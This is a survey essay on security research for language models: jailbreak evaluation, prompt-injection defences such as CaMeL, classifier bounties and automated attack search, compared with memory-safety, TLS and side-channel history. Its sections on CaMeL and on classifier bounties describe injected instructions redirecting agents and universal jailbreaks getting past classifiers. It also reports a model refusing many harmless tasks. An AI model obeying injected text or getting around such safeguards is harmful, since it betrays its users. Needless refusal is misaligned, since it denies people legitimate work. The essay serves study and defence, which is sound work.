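An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the model's answer while moving each pixel value by at most 8/255, and anyone can check both conditions. A jailbreak's success is harder to check because it depends on whether the answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Early papers searched answers for certain phrases, while most now use another language model to judge them. Even people struggle to judge the answers, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work.

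Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on what the attacker may do. In attacks on image classifiers, researchers require the altered picture to resemble the original, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the input was, so attackers may write anything at any length. In some studies they may even retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial. Some inputs still shouldn't count as attacks, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user typed in, because the user gains nothing from the answer.

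The problems are harder to solve for language models than for images because attacks are harder to search for. An attacker can change an image's pixel values smoothly to increase the loss. Text consists of separate tokens and there is no formula for harm, so automated searches optimize a rough substitute and often do little better than random guessing. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find the strongest attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks on images outperformed people.

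Defences developed for image classifiers are harder to apply to language models. Adversarial training works because it uses images that are close to the worst case, but training a language model on known jailbreaks prepares it mainly for those jailbreaks. Randomized smoothing guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same within a certain distance of an image, and no comparable distance exists for jailbreaks.

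Unreliable judges make attacks and defences hard to evaluate. Some count any answer except a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same attacks. Researchers also have to check that a defence leaves the model useful, which is hard because a chatbot has far more uses than an accuracy test can cover. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to test the system the first team attacked.

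Rando and colleagues list seven specific difficulties. They find the same six in both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but only three in membership inference. Success is often easier to judge in prompt injection than in jailbreaks because the attacker has a clear goal, such as making the agent send an email.

### Objections, and what they mean for the balance

One of the four opposing views discussed in the position paper is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could study jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a few words, but they have mostly chosen not to. This view is compatible with the paper's complaint, since a realistic problem can still be too vague to measure progress on.

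Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to give the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but never to pictures of cats, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what a chatbot must never say or to test that it never says it. Some researchers look inside the model for signs of a forbidden answer, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed against newer attacks.

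Some people think several layers of imperfect protection could reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but warn that complicated systems whose details are kept secret are hard for outsiders to test. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this progress is against typical attacks, and that most models still fail against the strongest ones.

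They recommend that every paper state whether it is about real security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A paper on real security can be valuable without a precise measure of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper on scientific understanding should study a narrow, formal problem on which researchers can compare results. By these standards, a paper that raises a success rate by a few points on a loosely defined benchmark has little value for either purpose.

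Neither more attacks nor more defences will produce progress unless researchers agree on the problem. One team might report that its attack succeeds 80% of the time, and another that its defence lets through only 20% of attacks. If the first team counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success and the second counted only detailed instructions, both figures could describe the same undefended model. Rewarding defence papers more would produce more figures that nobody can compare.

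Agreeing on a problem isn't enough either, since researchers have had an agreed problem for images for about a decade and haven't solved it. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't make progress on narrow problems, they have little hope with broader ones. But a broader problem may allow solutions that the narrow one rules out. The designer of an agent can restrict what the agent can do, whereas an image classifier has to answer from the picture it receives.

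### Restricting what an agent may do

Most defences either train the model to resist attacks or filter what it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past most of the published jailbreak and prompt injection defences it examined. Designers often test such defences only on fixed collections of known attacks, a mistake that most researchers on adversarial examples had learned to avoid by 2020.

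*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an adaptive attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that succeeded used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such checks work well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password, but nobody can write a complete list of harmful advice.

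CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also relies on ordinary code, and applies it to agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system works like this:

1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
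2. A "quarantined" language model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, stores the summary with a record of where it came from.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that private information may go only to people with permission to read it.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to email the notes to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but can only write a misleading summary. The program has no step that emails a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack, which is important because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that language models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from text that outsiders supply, as Willison (2026) reports.

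CaMeL leaves some attacks possible. A false statement in the notes can still end up in the summary. If the program uses the notes to choose between actions, such as emailing one of two colleagues, an attacker who controls the notes can influence the choice.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion when they tested five language models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One likely reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any tool's output.

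On another benchmark, which they adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The benefit varied greatly between models. CaMeL reduced the success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without it. These were a fixed set of known attacks, so the results can't measure the value of a guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale adaptive testing in which attacks got past every leading model tested. CaMeL could therefore still add security for a company using GPT-5.5, though it might make the company's agents less useful.

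The few attacks that still succeeded revealed a weakness in how agents communicate. The first agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to the second, whose privileged model treated the text as a genuine request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that CaMeL's guarantee fails in any such system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. They fixed this by sending untrusted text through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model can't read. No attack succeeded after that, and the fix reduced the completion rate on the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average. Attacks on single agents would not have revealed this weakness, so the paper, which also contains the defence, is a good example of attack research justified by a change in the systems.

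### Classifiers around the model

CaMeL does not defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted. Anthropic defends its models against them with classifiers, separate models that stop an answer if it would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

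*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme in which outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the first version of the classifiers on most of a set of dangerous questions. The first version refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. Each finding in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

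| Design | Attempts | Findings | Findings per million attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal signals as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

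Reading the request and the answer together helps because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. The last design saves computing power by reusing numbers the protected model has already calculated and sending only about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

The fall in cost is much better established than the improvement in security. If the newest design were no more secure than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of one finding or none. The testers also attacked different underlying models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through.

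A bounty can also miss attacks that other people find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, against the third design in the table. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The newest design withstood 1,736 hours of testing in the bounty, but outside experts could still find a universal jailbreak for it.

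Independent tests support the view that layers of protection can make attacks expensive. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use, so the shortage of defences for language models is partly due to developers not adopting existing ones, as it is for models in phone apps.

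The differences are just as large for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, in which attackers given up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Even 2.3% is a high rate for an agent that handles private email. An attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 30 unrelated targets would have about an even chance of compromising at least one.

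### Disputes over severity

In June 2026, a disagreement about one jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend a leading model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

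Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, went further, arguing in remarks that Willison quotes that the researchers had asked for ordinary bug fixing and that the model had not bypassed anything. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. If Moussouris was right, the classifier made the model less useful in order to block a technique that was not an attack.

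Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with several partners. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system with similar criteria.

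A scale like this would let people compare papers. An attack paper could report the severity of what it found, and a defence paper could report the most severe attack that still works. But severity changes with time. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but now rates zero because every scanner detects it. An attack paper can therefore become less important even if nobody fixes the model.

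### Automated search for attacks

AI systems can now do some of the work of attack researchers. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of existing attack programs, their past results and a script for scoring new ones. The agents proposed changes, tested them with a fixed amount of computing power and tried again. The resulting algorithms outperformed all 30-plus existing ones in the comparison, and some also worked on a model the agents had not used in their search. The comparison was with other algorithms, so it doesn't show that the agents can beat human experts. The new algorithms also need full access to a model's internals.

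There is less evidence that AI systems can design good defences. Language models write training examples for Anthropic's classifiers, but people designed the classifiers. Attacks are easier to automate because a successful attack gives the agent a clear signal. An agent looking for defences gets a reliable signal only if it tests them against strong attacks. Otherwise it will find defences that stop those attacks and little else. MeanSparse, similarly, seemed to improve image classifiers until someone tried a stronger attack.

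Cheap automated search lowers the value of papers that slightly improve a known attack. If a researcher spends three months raising an attack's success rate by five percentage points, and an agent could do the same over a weekend for $1,000, the paper saves its readers $1,000 rather than three months of work. People would still have to recognise new kinds of weakness in new kinds of system, as with text that passes between agents, and decide which failures matter.

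Attackers can use the same tools as defenders, but not always as effectively. A company can run a search like Claudini's on its own model, while outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's parameters, and the company can block suspicious accounts. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so both sides have the same access, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

Automated search may help defence research most by making defences easier to test. *Claudini* argues that automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. Reviewers could then reject many broken defences before publication, and the few people skilled at breaking defences could concentrate on the ones that survive. These experts would still be needed, since finding the universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed took both automated tools and a lot of expert effort.

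## Attack and defence in older fields of computer security

Programmers have struggled with memory errors since at least the 1980s, and a flaw in one famous security protocol went unnoticed for 18 years. Research on adversarial examples is younger. The older fields offer evidence about what slows the cycle of attack and repair, how long that takes, and who does the work.

### Memory corruption

Programs written in C and C++ manage memory without automatic checks. If a programmer sets aside room for 100 characters and forgets to check the length of what a user types, a longer input overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This error is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may hold the return address, which is where the processor continues after it finishes the current task. An attacker who replaces that address can make the processor run code of the attacker's choosing. In another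 SIGARCH post, Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang give the Morris worm of 1988, which used a buffer overflow, as an example of an attack that exposed a new class of weakness.

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) divides memory-corruption attacks into steps and sorts the defences by the step they block.

| Defence | What it blocks | How an attacker can get around it |
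|---|---|---|
| Stack canary (a secret value beside the return address, checked before the address is used) | Overflows that run across the return address | Overwrite the address directly, or change a different pointer |
| Non-executable data | Running code that the attacker has put in memory | Chain together pieces of the program's own code |
| Address randomisation | Knowing where those pieces are | Use a memory error to read out an address |
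| Control-flow integrity | Jumps that the source code doesn't allow | Change ordinary data, such as a record of who is an administrator |

The first three defences were in wide use by 2013. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against programs such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, that got past both non-executable data and address randomisation. But each exploit had to leak an address and then reuse existing code, so the defences had made the attacker's job harder. By contrast, the image defences that hid the gradient left the model's weak points in place, so an attacker only needed a better way to search for them.

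A complete defence already existed for overflows and other out-of-bounds errors. SoftBound, a research tool, records where each object in memory begins and ends and checks every use of a pointer against those limits. Its designers proved that it catches every out-of-bounds access, but it slowed programs by 67% on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences seldom become widespread if they slow programs by more than about 10%. Defences also fail to spread if programmers have to rewrite their code or can't use old libraries. The field therefore lacked a complete defence that was practical enough for wide use. Membership inference has the same problem, because differential privacy provides a guarantee but reduces accuracy too much for many users.

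Safer programming languages were the obvious remedy, but Szekeres and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++. Google's Android developers avoided most of that work by leaving most of the old code alone and writing more of the new code in Rust. Rust gives programmers similar control to C++, but its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, these vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

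*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure comes from a single bug in 5 million lines, which Google fixed before release. Chance couldn't explain much of the gap. If the true Rust rate were 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding so few bugs. A more serious problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs. Google is also reporting on its own project.

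The figures are evidence against the common objection that "unsafe" code undermines Rust's safety. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do some things that the compiler normally forbids. If those 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities.

Rust may have spread partly because it saved Google's developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers have a reason to adopt a defence that makes their ordinary work easier, even if nobody is willing to pay for security. Still, memory errors didn't fall below a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities until 37 years after the Morris worm, and a lot of C and C++ code remains in use elsewhere.

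### Rando's claim about buffer overflows

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* presents research on buffer overflows as a model for research on language models. It claims that after *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, a famous guide to buffer overflows, was published, researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further overflow attacks.

Rando gives no count, so the "hundreds" is hard to check. The survey by Szekeres and colleagues fits his account, since the attack research it describes is mostly about new methods, such as reusing a program's own code. But survey writers leave out repetitive papers, so the survey would look much the same even if hundreds had been published. Walter and colleagues counted abstracts from academic security conferences and found more defensive work than offensive work. This is also consistent with Rando's claim, though their count starts only in 2014.

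Some later papers were valuable even though they used old-fashioned overflows. Sethumadhavan and Tang mention researchers who took control of a car's brakes over the internet. The overflow was not especially new, but the attack showed that manufacturers had failed to separate the brakes from the car's internet-connected parts.

People also kept finding many ordinary overflows without writing research papers about them. They reported these flaws to software companies, sold them, or used them in hacking contests, where contestants broke into Google's Chrome browser four times in 2012. A public database called CVE records known flaws. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar database for machine learning, where people could submit examples such as videos in which a detector misses a pedestrian. If researchers could get some credit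 for an entry, they would have less reason to turn every successful jailbreak into a paper.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages safely. In Needham and Schroeder's protocol, two people, Alice and Bob, each have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Each also generates a secret random number for the session.

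1. Alice sends Bob her name and her number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read the first message and only Alice the second, so each appears to have proved their identity. Someone who merely intercepts and forges messages can't read either number.

Lowe's attack requires Alice to willingly start a session with a dishonest user, Mallory. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Bob thinks Alice is contacting him and replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply but forwards it to Alice, who assumes it comes from Mallory. She decrypts it and returns Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory. Mallory can now send Bob's number back to him, and Bob believes he is talking to Alice.

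The fix is to include Bob's name in the second message. Alice, who expects a reply from Mallory, would then see that it came from Bob and stop.

The repair added one word, but the attack greatly changed what researchers assumed about attackers. Researchers went on to consider attackers who can steal long-term keys from a computer's memory, exploit poor random numbers, or read part of what a computer stores during a session. This work led to better protocols and to software that checks a protocol against a precisely described attacker.

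### TLS before and after version 1.3

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects most web traffic. Netscape released SSL, the predecessor of TLS, in 1995. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (Van der Merwe, 2018) describes how versions up to TLS 1.2 went through a cycle of design, release, attack and patch.

One attack on encrypted connections recurred for two decades. In 1998, Bleichenbacher found that a server returned a distinctive error message if the secret a browser sent was in the wrong format after decryption. An attacker who had recorded an encrypted secret could send the server many altered versions of it and use the errors to work out the original. Under TLS 1.0, servers were supposed to continue with a random secret instead of reporting an error. Researchers then found other ways to tell when the format was wrong, and the DROWN attack used the same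 idea as late as 2016. A safer format was available, but TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old one for compatibility with earlier versions.

In many other cases, someone had described the weakness long before anyone exploited it. The table is newly compiled from van der Merwe's account and the publications it cites.

| Weakness | Early warning | Attack | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable starting values for encryption | 1995 | BEAST, 2011 | 16 |
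| Confusion between different sets of algorithms | 1996 | Logjam, 2015 | 19 |
| Patterns in the output of the RC4 cipher | 2001 | Recovery of encrypted text, 2013 | 12 |
| Compression that reveals something about the content | 2002 | CRIME, 2012 | 10 |
| Different messages with the same MD5 fingerprint | 2005 | SLOTH, 2016 | 11 |
| A small timing difference left in TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Lucky 13, 2013 | 7 |

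The median gap is 11.5 years. The table includes only warnings that led to an attack, so it can't show how often warnings were false alarms. Van der Merwe concludes that the people who design and run TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would deal with a weakness. Some responses made matters worse. After BEAST, many sites switched to RC4, although researchers had known about patterns in its output for a decade.

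These attacks exploited known weaknesses, but they were worth publishing because they changed what people did. Much of their value arose because people had failed to act on earlier warnings. If people in a field took theoretical weaknesses more seriously, they would need fewer demonstrations.

The working group responsible for TLS tried a different approach with version 1.3, publishing drafts from April 2014 and asking researchers to analyse them before release. It removed RC4, compression and other features that had caused trouble. One early design would have let an attacker who gained brief access to a server's signing system impersonate the server for a long time. The group fixed this by requiring a new signature for every connection, which made the protocol somewhat slower.

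Cremers, Horvat and colleagues checked drafts of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that, within a given model, none exist. While studying a planned extension of the tenth draft, they found that an attacker could impersonate a user who logged in partway through a session. The protocol had not been released, so fixing the flaw did not require updating millions of servers.

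Van der Merwe argues that the old process rewarded researchers most for dramatic attacks on released versions, while the new one let them have an impact before anyone was at risk. The change did produce publications. *TLS 1.3*, a set of slides from 2016, counts nine papers at a workshop, three at IEEE S&P and at least three security proofs of drafts. IEEE S&P publishes more attack papers than defence papers on AI in Zhang's sample, but it published these three, so its reviewers do accept defensive work when the claims are precise and there is a good way to check them.

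Some attackers were also good at defence. Van der Merwe helped to develop attacks on RC4 in TLS and also helped to analyse TLS 1.3 with Tamarin. As in research on adversarial examples, these attackers were specialists who already knew the system well.

Analysis tools had also improved, so incentives were only part of the explanation. Published proofs about earlier versions of TLS did not consider how different ways of starting or resuming a connection might interact, and the Triple Handshake attack exploited such an interaction in 2014. If the working group had asked for analyses ten years earlier, researchers might have given it false reassurance.

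TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018, 23 years after SSL, but releasing a better protocol doesn't remove the old ones. In February 2018, about 90% of the websites in one large survey supported TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999. Around 3.5%, or roughly 5,000 sites, supported a version of SSL that the internet's standards body had formally abandoned in 2011. A sound protocol can also be implemented badly. Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* attributes flaws such as Heartbleed mostly to a lack of testing and notes that they were not problems with the protocol.

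### Side channels

A program can follow its specification and still reveal a secret through the time it takes or the power it uses. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

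Researchers published timing attacks on cryptography in the 1990s, followed by differential power analysis, which recovers a smart card's key from many measurements of its power use. Sethumadhavan and Tang date the first attacks that exploited processors' internal workings to the 2000s. Fully fixing Lucky 13, a timing attack on TLS, took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation, because the program had to take the same time whether or not a message was valid.

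Masking is a defence that comes with a proof. The device splits each secret bit s into n shares,

s = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It chooses all but one of the shares at random and sets the last so that the equation holds. An attacker who learns any n − 1 of the shares learns nothing about s, because the missing share could equally well be 0 or 1. The device then has to calculate with the shares without ever putting them back together. The proof assumes that each measurement reveals a limited number of shares. If a circuit accidentally combines two of them on one wire, a single measurement may reveal more than the proof allows.

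In January 2018, after two decades of attacks, and defences with proofs, two attacks called Spectre and Meltdown sent researchers in the field back to discovering basic weaknesses. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small and fast memory, and an attacker can detect them by timing. Some software carefully written to resist earlier timing attacks was vulnerable because its programmers had considered only the instructions the program was supposed to run.

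Attacks on processors have also helped to get existing defences adopted. In 2015, Sethumadhavan and other researchers showed that a web page could carry out such an attack on a visitor's computer. In response, the makers of several major browsers added protections based on an approach suggested in a 2012 paper.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

The usual reason for hunting flaws is that criminals can no longer use the ones researchers find and fix. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questions whether this makes software noticeably safer. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for many years.

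A slow decline would be hard to detect even if it existed. If a program had 5,000 flaws and people found and fixed 1% of the remaining ones each year, the number found would fall from 50 in the first year to about 45 ten years later. Chance alone could easily change the number by seven in any year, which is more than the decline over the whole period.

The benefit of fixing a flaw also depends on whether an attacker would have found it. If attackers find 50 of 5,000 flaws a year at random, they have only a 1% chance of finding a particular one in a year. Announcing that flaw could do more harm than good, because attackers learn about it before everyone has installed the repair. Rescorla (2004) argued on a mailing list that a bug he found and kept secret would probably lead to no break-ins. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla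 replied that this was an open question and needed more study.

Another participant in the 2004 discussion asked what "other security work" people would do if they stopped looking for flaws. The same question applies to Zhang's proposal. The participant suggested fixing badly configured systems, which were plentiful and easy to find. The equivalent in machine learning might be encrypting the models in phone apps, which protects people but would rarely be enough for a research paper.

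Some evidence suggests that flaws do become scarcer. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment studied the OpenBSD operating system and predicted how quickly its stock of vulnerabilities would shrink. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter used more data and found that the decline started later and was slower than predicted. One operating system is weak evidence, particularly since OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security.

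Adversarial examples are much less likely to run out than software vulnerabilities, because one photograph can be altered in so many ways that correcting the model's answer to one altered version barely reduces the number that still fool it. Finding another example is therefore useful mainly if it reveals a cause that developers can remove, just as the programming language Rust removes the cause of many memory errors without anyone having to find each one.

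### When it is enough to react

Security experts usually advise organisations to anticipate attacks. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that, under certain conditions, a defender who only reacts to attacks can do almost as well as one who anticipates them.

In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into and through a system. If the defender spends d(e) on route e, and w(e) measures how hard that route is to defend, an attack that uses several routes costs the attacker

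cost = sum of d(e) / w(e) over the routes used.

The attacker's return is the value of what they gain divided by the cost of the attack. The defender tries to keep this return low so that attackers will go elsewhere. In one example, an attacker can break into a web server and then into a more valuable database behind it. If the defender splits the budget equally between the server and the database, the attacker's return is at most 1. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the return rises to 5, because breaking into the database from there costs nothing extra. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker can take over the web server for free.

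The reactive defender doesn't know the routes or what the attacker wants. After each attack, the defender moves part of the budget to the routes the attacker used. A route used c times gets a share of the budget proportional to (1/β)^(c/w), where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8 and one of two equally defensible routes has been used three times and the other once, the first gets about 61% of the budget and the second about 39%. Defenders put nearly everything into stopping the last attack if they set β too low, and barely react if they set it too high.

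For any ε above zero, given enough rounds and a suitable β, the attacker's return is at most 1 + ε times what it would be against the best fixed plan, even if whoever made that plan knew the whole system in advance. The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget freely, and that the defender can see how each attack worked.

A spam filter meets these conditions fairly well, since its operator can survive some unwanted messages, examine them and adjust the filter. A hospital that releases a model trained on patients' records doesn't meet them, because it may never learn that someone has used membership inference and it can't recall copies of the model. Waiting to react would also be reckless when a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. Proofs and testing before release matter more in these cases.

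The theorem is less relevant to how researchers should divide their time. It compares ways of spending a budget on defences whose effectiveness is fixed, whereas defence researchers try to make defences more effective for the same spending. In the model's terms, Rust reduced w, which the defender can't do by spending the budget.

### Where machine learning is different

Memory safety has an exact definition. A program must not read or write outside the limits of an object, or use an object after freeing its memory. A computer can check this without any information about the program's purpose. The designers of TLS could likewise specify who should be able to learn a key. An image classifier should, roughly, label pictures as a sensible person would, but nobody can write that as a rule that a computer can check, and if such a rule existed, it might not be necessary to train a classifier.

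Evtimov and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined machine learning systems with millions of users. Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs, such as text that is too long. A self-driving car should ignore a picture of a stop sign that someone projects onto the road, but its designers have no simple rule for recognising projections. They could train a second model to detect them, but that model might be vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

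Some threats to machine learning can be specified exactly. Differential privacy defines what a training method may reveal about one record, and CaMeL's policies define where an agent may send data. The older fields are a better guide for these threats, because researchers can prove a property, others can check the proof, and progress means reducing the loss of performance. Decades of work on memory errors give much less reason to expect a similar solution for jailbreaks and adversarial examples.

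Models are also harder to repair than ordinary programs. A programmer can usually correct an overflow by adding a check, without changing the rest of the program, while retraining a model may change its answers to many unrelated inputs. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems that stored a model's outputs for later use by other software. Developers had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had produced enough outputs, so known weaknesses often remained for a long time. The developers found it quicker to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences around it.

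They also found opportunities for defence in the surrounding system. Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a system could stop responding after several suspicious inputs. Many of the vulnerabilities came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and programmers can correct that code in the usual way.

Deciding how much to publish is harder in machine learning than in cryptography. The designers of TLS 1.3 could follow Kerckhoffs' principle and publish everything except the users' keys, but a model has no such key. Publishing its parameters lets more people test it, but also lets attackers calculate its gradients, which is still the most efficient way to find adversarial examples. Developers can give outsiders private access instead, but then fewer people look for flaws, and the developer chooses who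 they are.
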